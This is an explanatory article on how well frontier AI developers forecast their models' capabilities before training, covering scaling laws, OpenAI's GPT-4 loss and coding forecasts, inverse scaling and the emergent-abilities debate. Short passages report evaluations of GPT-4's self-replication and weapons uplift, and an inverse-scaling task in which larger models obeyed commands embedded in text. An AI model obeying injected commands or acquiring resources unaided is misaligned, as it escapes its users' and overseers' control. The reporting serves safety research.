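# How well frontier AI developers predict their own models' capabilities before training

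## What it means to predict a model before it is trained

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The companies that build these models try to forecast how a new one will perform before they train it. They train a series of much smaller models, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the planned model. Large sums of money depend on these forecasts, and so does safety, since a developer who knew that a model could help someone write malware or make a weapon could prepare safeguards before the model existed. How much trust a forecast deserves depends on what the developer is forecasting and how much of the model already exists at the time.

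### How developers build a model, and why they forecast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and reward good outputs while penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Then they add tools and filters, release the system and monitor its use.

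The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. For example, Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. This formula gives 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²³ that the project reports.

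Developers cannot afford to improve a full-scale model the way engineers normally improve a machine, by repeatedly building and testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason for the company's work on prediction, since extensive tuning of the particular model is not feasible for very large training runs. Developers therefore find the settings on small models and need some assurance that they will work the first time at full scale.

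Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers the whole company, not one model. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, written at Anthropic, argue that predictable returns are a major reason companies invest in large models, because they make the investment less risky.

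### Loss, benchmark scores and dangerous abilities

A developer can forecast at least three things about an untrained model, which this section covers from easiest to hardest.

The easiest quantity to predict is pre-training loss, the average error a model makes when predicting the next token, or piece of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, a demonstration page for one of Marin's models, colours a token full red as a surprise when its loss reaches 4.61. Averaging the losses over a large body of text gives one number for the whole model, and lower is better.

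Developers forecast that number with a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's loss or score to its compute, size or data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, while A and α determine how far above the floor a model sits and how quickly more compute narrows the gap. The developer estimates the three constants from small pilot runs, then plugs in the large run's compute to get the prediction.

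Small errors in α produce larger forecast errors the further the curve is extrapolated. Suppose the curve is exactly right at the largest pilot run but α is too high by 0.005. The forecast gap above the floor will be about 1% too small at ten times the compute and about 3.4% too small at a thousand times. The pilot runs also need well-chosen hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each scale. With 4 configurations they could see no law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate.

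A well-made forecast of loss can be accurate. Marin forecast the final loss of its 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. That percentage makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because the predicted and actual losses both include the floor, which more compute can't reduce. If the loss were 2.0 nats and the floor 1.7 (invented figures), an error of 0.2% would be 0.004 nats, or 1.3% of the 0.3 nats that compute can still change, which is still close.

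A benchmark score, which measures a model on a fixed set of tasks such as exam questions or short programming problems, is harder to predict than loss. Models with lower loss score higher on average, but loss is an average over everything in the text, and any one skill accounts for only a small part of that average. Ganguli and colleagues compare loss to seasonal averages and individual skills to daily weather. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that clean trends on aggregate test sets also obscure differences in performance between the kinds of text in those sets.

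Schaeffer and colleagues studied which steps in scoring multiple-choice tests make the results harder to predict. They started with the log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answer and measured how closely the result tracked compute after each step. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the initial log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed answers, and fell again when they converted the result to right or wrong. The correlation weakens because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong.

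Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding, also led by Lourie, that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a more hopeful view and forecasts benchmark results directly from training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accepts that such extrapolation can be reliable under controlled conditions. Frontier developers seldom work under such conditions. They often change the data and the training recipe between models, then apply post-training, which the same paper notes can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute. As a result, models with similar compute can have very different scores.

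The hardest thing to predict is whether a model will be able to do a dangerous task in the world, such as breaking into a protected network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers can measure loss and benchmark performance with a number. They have no comparable number for these tasks, because the outcome depends on the model, its tools, the user's skill and persistence, and obstacles outside software, such as obtaining materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. It also says that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those developers could test the finished models. A forecaster working before training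 has only small models, which may show no trace of the ability. Yet developers set capability thresholds, levels of danger at which they require stronger safeguards, for this kind of ability.

### What a developer knows at each point

People speak of "predicting" a model at four quite different moments.

Before the run, the developer has only the small models and the plan, and it can still change the design, delay the run or cancel it. Whether a forecast counts as made before training depends more on the information it uses than on its date. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the run had started, but says it used no partial results. If that is true, the forecast counts.

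Early in a run, the developer can extrapolate the model's own loss curve, which is much easier than predicting the loss before training. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered data on 485 published models and found that the final loss can generally be estimated about a third of the way through training. Partial results also reveal problems that were not foreseen before the run. In the retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin describes unstable loss at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps and a policy of changing the recipe mid-run when the evidence supported it. A forecast made before such a run describes the planned model, which may differ from the model that is actually trained.

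After training but before testing, a model already has its abilities, even if nobody knows what they are. Finding them requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra effort to bring out what the model can do. Ganguli and colleagues warn that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities, because nobody has yet supplied the inputs that would reveal them. In practice, the line between training and testing is blurred, because developers alternate between post-training a model and testing it.

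After release, users try inputs the developer did not think of. One case in the same paper is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything.

Only the first of these moments yields a forecast before training in the strict sense. The later ones matter a good deal for safety, but a developer that measures a dangerous skill in a finished model has not predicted it, and by then it has already paid for the training and has a model to secure.

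### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

The forecaster has to write the prediction down before the result is known, so that others can check it. This is called a registered forecast, and ideally it is public and dated. Without a record, people can too easily remember whichever version of the prediction came true.

A forecast needs a range as well as a best guess, because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* shows that the uncertainty band around a loss forecast widens with distance from the pilot runs, and even that band depends on the power law and its floor being correct. The forecast should also cover hard cases. A developer that forecasts only tasks on which its small models already show a steady trend has picked the tasks where extrapolation is likely to work. It has left out the skills that small models lack, which are the most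 likely to surprise it.

Finally, someone has to score the prediction against the model's benchmark result. Forecasters often give an 80% range, meaning a range that should contain the result four times in five. A standard way to score such a range is the interval score, which is the width of the range plus, if the result falls outside it, a penalty of ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better.

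| Forecaster | 80% range | Width | Distance of miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 to 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 30 to 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 70 to 72 | 2 | 4 | 2 + (10 × 4) = 42 |

A does best. B was right, but its range was so wide that it would have been hard to plan around. C is penalized heavily for false precision but still beats B, which seems fair because C missed by only four points.

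Checking whether a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time takes a series of forecasts, not just one. If the ranges are well calibrated and the results are independent, all ten of ten ranges will contain the result about 11% of the time, while five or fewer will do so only about 3% of the time. A forecaster whose ranges contain the result in only five of ten cases is therefore probably overconfident.

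### Which forecasts become public

Suppose a forecaster gets five of ten predictions right but publishes only those five. The public record is then five out of five, which looks better than an honest forecaster's record.

The main weakness of the evidence on frontier models is that developers decide which forecasts to publish, usually after they know how the forecasts turned out. Successes may therefore be over-represented, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Developers can have reasons for withholding information other than wanting to look good. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data from the same report in which it described its successful forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies across the industry have the same incentive to keep important information proprietary, and that public knowledge of how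 they develop and evaluate their most advanced models is limited.

Some failed forecasts could also go unseen even if every company were candid about the models it sells. Denain and Wu list models that companies train and never release among the costs of research. A model that falls far short of its forecast is likely to be among them, and its forecast would probably go unpublished too.

The remedy is to register forecasts in advance, which commits the forecaster before the result can influence the decision to publish. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Marin registered its loss forecast, which makes its 0.2% error more persuasive than if it had released the forecast after training. But Marin's run was small. At the chip speeds and prices Denain and Wu assume,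 10²³ FLOP costs roughly $250,000, while OpenAI spent about $500 million on its final runs in 2024.

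## GPT-4, 2023: forecasting loss and coding scores from small runs

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The accompanying technical report described two forecasts the company had made from much smaller models, one of GPT-4's loss and the other of how often it would solve a set of programming problems. Both forecasts were close. In its release announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately ahead of time. This claim is narrower than it may sound, because neither forecast covered most of what people wanted to know about GPT-4, such as whether it could pass a bar exam or help someone make a weapon.

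### The loss forecast

To forecast loss, OpenAI fitted this curve to its small models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the usual scaling law with different letters. The floor on the loss is c, the size of the gap above it is set by a, and the negative exponent b determines how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and no amount of training will make that choice fully predictable.

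The small models used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI trained them with the same methodology as GPT-4 because a fitted curve describes only one way of training. The company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run, which revealed bugs. The forecast was partly another test of the software, since a GPT-4 loss far from the curve would have given the engineers reason to suspect a fault.

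OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. This was a sensible precaution, because a model can get a low loss on text it has memorised. The forecast only covers how well GPT-4 predicts OpenAI's code, not other text such as French or chemistry. OpenAI says the forecast had "high accuracy" and shows GPT-4 on the fitted line in a plot, but it gives no percentage error to compare with Marin's 0.2%.

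### How far a small error can carry

An example with invented constants shows why it is hard to forecast the loss of a run with 10,000 times the compute. If one unit is the compute used by the largest small run, the big run uses 10,000 units. Suppose the developer fits a = 1, b = −0.10 and c = 1. Small runs at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 unit then have losses of 2.585, 2.259 and 2.000. The forecast loss for the big run is 10,000^(−0.10) + 1, or 1.398.

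Now suppose the true exponent is −0.09.

| Compute (largest small run = 1) | Forecast loss (b = −0.10) | Actual loss (b = −0.09) | Forecast gap above the floor is too small by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.794 | 1.813 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.631 | 1.661 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.501 | 1.537 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.398 | 1.437 | 8.8% |

Even a small miss of about 0.04 would take a lot of compute to make up. With the true exponent, the developer would need about 27,800 units of compute, 2.8 times the planned run, to reach the loss it had expected from 10,000.

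The small runs might not reveal the error, because a wrong floor can offset a wrong exponent. A second curve with a = 0.9, b = −0.1087 and c = 1.1 gives losses of 2.585, 2.256 and 2.000 at the three small runs, all within 0.003 of the original curve. With a little noise in the measurements, nobody could tell the two apart. But at 10,000 units the second curve gives 1.431, and the difference between the curves is more than ten times as large. An accurate forecast at this distance is therefore an achievement, even on one narrow kind of text.

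### The coding forecast

Loss means little to anyone deciding how to release a model, so OpenAI also tried to forecast something easier to interpret. It chose HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions and then checks whether they work. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that small models roughly followed this power law:

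−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a set of problems P, with the sign reversed. A value of zero means the model solves every problem on every attempt, and higher values are worse. The positive constants α and k come from the fit. OpenAI based this forecast on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

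The average logarithm of the pass rate differs from the ordinary average that results tables usually report. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its ordinary average is 50%, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that passes both problems 30% of the time. Low pass rates weigh heavily in the average logarithm, and a pass rate of zero makes it infinite. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure, because a model may need a great many attempts to succeed once. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them.

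This restriction makes the calculation possible, but it also excludes the problems that would reveal a new ability. The forecast was about how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. OpenAI hypothesised that the same law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but could not check this where pass rates were too low to measure.

OpenAI plotted the result for the third-easiest bucket and described that forecast as very accurate. The forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not report the size of this miss or explain it.

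The logarithmic scale may partly explain why the forecast missed on the easiest problems. If the forecast pass rate is 99% and the actual one is 97%, the negative logarithm triples from 0.01 to 0.03. The formula also sets no lower limit on this value, so it implies that enough compute will bring every pass rate to 100%. A badly worded problem or a faulty test would make 100% impossible, which would matter most where the model is otherwise close to perfect.

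HumanEval was a fairly favourable choice for forecasting because it isn't multiple-choice, so it avoids the problem with wrong options that Schaeffer and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole benchmark, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but it published no forecast of GPT-4's overall score.

### What later work adds to the coding method

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) have since tried a similar law on more benchmarks, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a power law to the logarithm of the overall benchmark score, whereas OpenAI had averaged the logarithms for separate problems. Their version can therefore include problems that no model solves, as long as the overall score is above zero. They fitted the law to smaller runs and used it to forecast the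 scores of larger ones, up to 17 billion parameters. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 2.0 points across all twelve benchmarks. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

These results make it less likely that OpenAI's success was a fluke of one benchmark, but they don't show that the method works over as large an increase in compute. The largest Apple runs used at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs used for the fit, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. Like OpenAI, Krajewski and colleagues also had to discard results in the range where a model can barely do the task. They left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy.

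They also tested models with several attempts at each HumanEval problem. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with the number of attempts, and it rises faster for models with more training compute. A forecast of coding ability therefore has to specify the number of attempts, because an accurate forecast for one attempt could still understate what a user will get from the model by trying several times.

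Other recent work uses a run's early results to forecast its later ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that on AIME, a mathematics contest, a proxy measure extrapolated from earlier checkpoints almost exactly matched its actual value at a later checkpoint. Such a forecast is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but it can only be made after the run has started.

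### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI made its forecast of GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run started, although people often describe both GPT-4 forecasts as predictions made before training. It registered the coding forecast before training ended, using only information available before training began.

Both still count as forecasts of an untrained model if, as OpenAI says, neither used results from the run. Outsiders cannot verify this, because OpenAI published the forecasts only when it released GPT-4, after it knew the results, and it does not say where or exactly when it registered the coding forecast. "Before training ended" could mean well into the run, when staff would have known that it was going smoothly. A forecaster working before the start can only assume that it will.

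### Hindsight Neglect: a trend that reversed

OpenAI also gave an example of a skill that is hard to predict. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes.

One of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Each prompt opens with ten solved examples, in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses, and the correct answer is that he made the wrong decision.

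The test question follows the ten examples. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he made the wrong decision. But the examples also fit a simpler rule, to approve of any bet that won, and a model that follows this rule gets the question wrong.

Small models scored at about chance. At around 10²² FLOP, scores fell below chance, apparently because the models had become good enough to pick up a simpler rule. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Extending that trend would have predicted a very low score for GPT-4, but it scored 100%.

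Four months before GPT-4's release, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had offered a possible explanation. It tested the 11 prize-winning tasks on PaLM, a Google model with about five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and improved steadily on one. Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor and get the wrong answer, while large models can ignore it and do what the question asks. The researchers call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

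Even if they are right, this is of limited help to a forecaster. A falling score might mean that the models are partway to learning the task, but the scores alone don't show whether or when they will start to rise. In Memo Trap, another winning task, the model has to finish a famous phrase with an unexpected word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". GPT-4 scored below chance on this task and below every GPT-3 model, so a forecaster who expected the trend to reverse, as it had on Hindsight Neglect, would have been wrong.

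Improvement with scale can also reverse. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands inside them. Performance improved with scale up to about 10²¹ FLOP, then declined as models became better at following instructions and began to obey the embedded commands.

Some of GPT-4's jump on Hindsight Neglect may have come from changes in the training method rather than from scale. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models, and they could not tell whether the version OpenAI tested had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training. This would still be a problem for forecasters, because developers often change their methods.

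OpenAI notes that performance on a single HumanEval problem can also occasionally worsen with scale. Averaging over a bucket of problems smooths out these reversals, so the average was easier to forecast than any one problem.

### What OpenAI did not forecast

OpenAI published no forecast for most of GPT-4's best-known results. It tested the model on many exams written for people and on standard academic benchmarks, and the improvement over GPT-3.5 varied from test to test.

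| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| Hard Leetcode programming problems (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

A falling loss curve does not show which exam scores will rise or by how much. GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile of test takers on the bar exam, up from about the 10th for its predecessor. It scored twice as high as its predecessor on the AMC 12 math contest, but slightly lower on the AMC 10, a similar contest.

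Post-training does not explain why there were no exam forecasts. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concluded that exam ability comes mainly from pre-training. Small pre-trained models could therefore, in principle, have provided some information about exam scores. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. The large improvement came with post-training, so even a perfect forecast of the pre-trained model's score would have missed it.

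OpenAI published no forecast of dangerous skills either. It learned about them by testing the model with help from more than 50 outside experts. They found that GPT-4 could shorten research into unconventional weapons, in some cases by several hours, though its answers were often vague or wrong. It could also explain some vulnerabilities in code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help. The Center could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which OpenAI says was better in some relevant respects.

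OpenAI began some of this safety testing on earlier checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model. This gives earlier warning than testing only the finished model, but it still measures capabilities rather than predicting them before training. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading content because it had done better on related language tasks, but that inference relied on tests of GPT-4 itself. The company hired expert forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, to predict how the timing and publicity of the release might speed up competition between developers. It did not ask them to predict what the model would be able to do.

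GPT-4 turned out to be fairly weak at the most dangerous tasks, so the lack of a forecast for them probably did little harm in 2023. But because OpenAI made no such forecast, its two successful forecasts, of loss and coding scores, are no evidence that it could have predicted a dangerous model.

### The promise to register forecasts

OpenAI seems to have seen the two forecasts as a first step. It planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs began, which would have been earlier and broader than its forecasts for GPT-4. It also said in the release announcement that it wanted to predict capabilities increasingly far in advance.

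Forecasting remained one of OpenAI's stated aims through at least the end of 2023. In November, while the company was working on GPT-5, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) reported that chief executive Sam Altman expected the next flagship model to have more advanced features but gave no details. A month later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described the company's processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks from its models.

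A limited search in October 2026 found no published forecast of the promised kind for any later OpenAI model. The company may have registered some privately, and a fuller search might find a published one. In August 2024, a presentation on predictable scaling at Hot Chips (2024), a computer chip conference, still cited the 2023 GPT-4 report in its slides on scaling for loss and for practical capabilities. In a later update to its framework, OpenAI said it would continue to release its Preparedness findings with each frontier model. These findings are different from the promised forecasts. They include whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which the company assesses once it has a model to test.

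## The emergent-abilities dispute: sudden skills or an effect of scoring

OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 covered only problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. When small models score no better than chance on a skill, forecasters have no upward trend to extend. Researchers have argued since 2022 about what those flat scores mean. Some think large models gain abilities that smaller ones lack, while others think ability improves with size even among small models but the scoring hides it.

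### Scores that stay flat and then rise

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against training compute, the line stays near chance over a wide range and then climbs well above it. Extending the flat part would predict that the next model also fails, so Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could foresee such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. They gathered dozens of examples from published results, including these:

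| Task | Models at or near chance | First model clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | Smaller versions of GPT-3 | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Models of about 10²² FLOP or less | GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | PaLM with 540 billion parameters, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

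GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test had already misled its developer, OpenAI. Its researchers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later passed with the same general design as GPT-3 and much more compute. But the PaLM model that passed had almost nine times as many parameters as the next smaller one, so the scores can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or built up gradually between those two sizes.

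The compute at which a score rises also varies between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to score above chance. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower such thresholds and did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" applied the same idea to techniques for improving a model's performance. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less and helped those trained with 10²³, although another team soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. A developer who tried either technique only on small models might have abandoned it.

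### How all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models' outputs improve smoothly with size, and that the researcher's choice of score makes this improvement look like a sudden jump.

Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls steadily as the number of parameters, N, grows:

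loss per token = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p that the model gives to the correct token is then e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, every one of them must be right, and errors are independent, then the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
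|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.01% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.40 to 0.60 per token adds about half a percentage point to the score, and going from 0.60 to 0.80 adds ten points. The smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. Judging by the last column alone, the model appears to gain the ability suddenly, even though the number of wrong tokens fell steadily throughout.

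A short test can make improvement look more sudden. A model with a 0.6% chance of answering each question correctly has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Gaps between model sizes add to the effect, because a steep but continuous rise can look like a jump when the graph includes few large models. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't really true, but found that the formula still matches the shape of the published results.

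### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested its scoring explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of it, at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers earned credit, scores rose sharply with model size on answers of four or five digits. The same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With a larger test set, every model beat chance even under the all-or-nothing score, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

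Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. They got more direct evidence by rescoring LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where its performance had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

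The researchers also warned that some apparent jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (they say about a million). With that many, a few would probably look like jumps even if none were real.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

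The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden, but not that this happened in every language task. Schaeffer and colleagues say their paper should not be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper was influential and won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

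The two sides partly agreed. Wei and colleagues had already written that scoring by exact string match might make gradual improvement look like emergence. They had measured loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The loss measurements also didn't help them predict the scale at which a score would rise.

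### Evidence that some jumps survive a change of score

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the scoring argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The most detailed reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They objected to defining emergence by model size because Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. LLaMA did so with less compute because it trained on more and better-filtered text. They therefore proposed comparing models by pre-training loss instead.

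"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) reports results for more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems), models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

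Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose, as accuracy had. The Brier score improved even before the threshold, which seems to support the scoring explanation, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not real progress on the task.

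The arithmetic supports their argument. On a question with four options, giving each option a probability of 0.25 produces a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. Giving 0.70 to one option at random and 0.10 to each of the others produces an average score of 1.02. A model that is only guessing could therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 by spreading its probabilities evenly, while still getting 25% of the questions right. The Brier scores of Du's models were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

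This is good evidence that the scoring rule does not explain every flat line, but the check with continuous measures covered only the two multiple-choice exams, not the mathematics problems. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the pattern is more a delayed improvement than a sudden jump. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens.

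### Why the all-or-nothing score may be the one to forecast

Even where a smoother score exists, it may not measure what people want to know. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects that substitute measures reveal little about scores such as exact match and do not explain why those scores suddenly rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about most may be inherently discontinuous.

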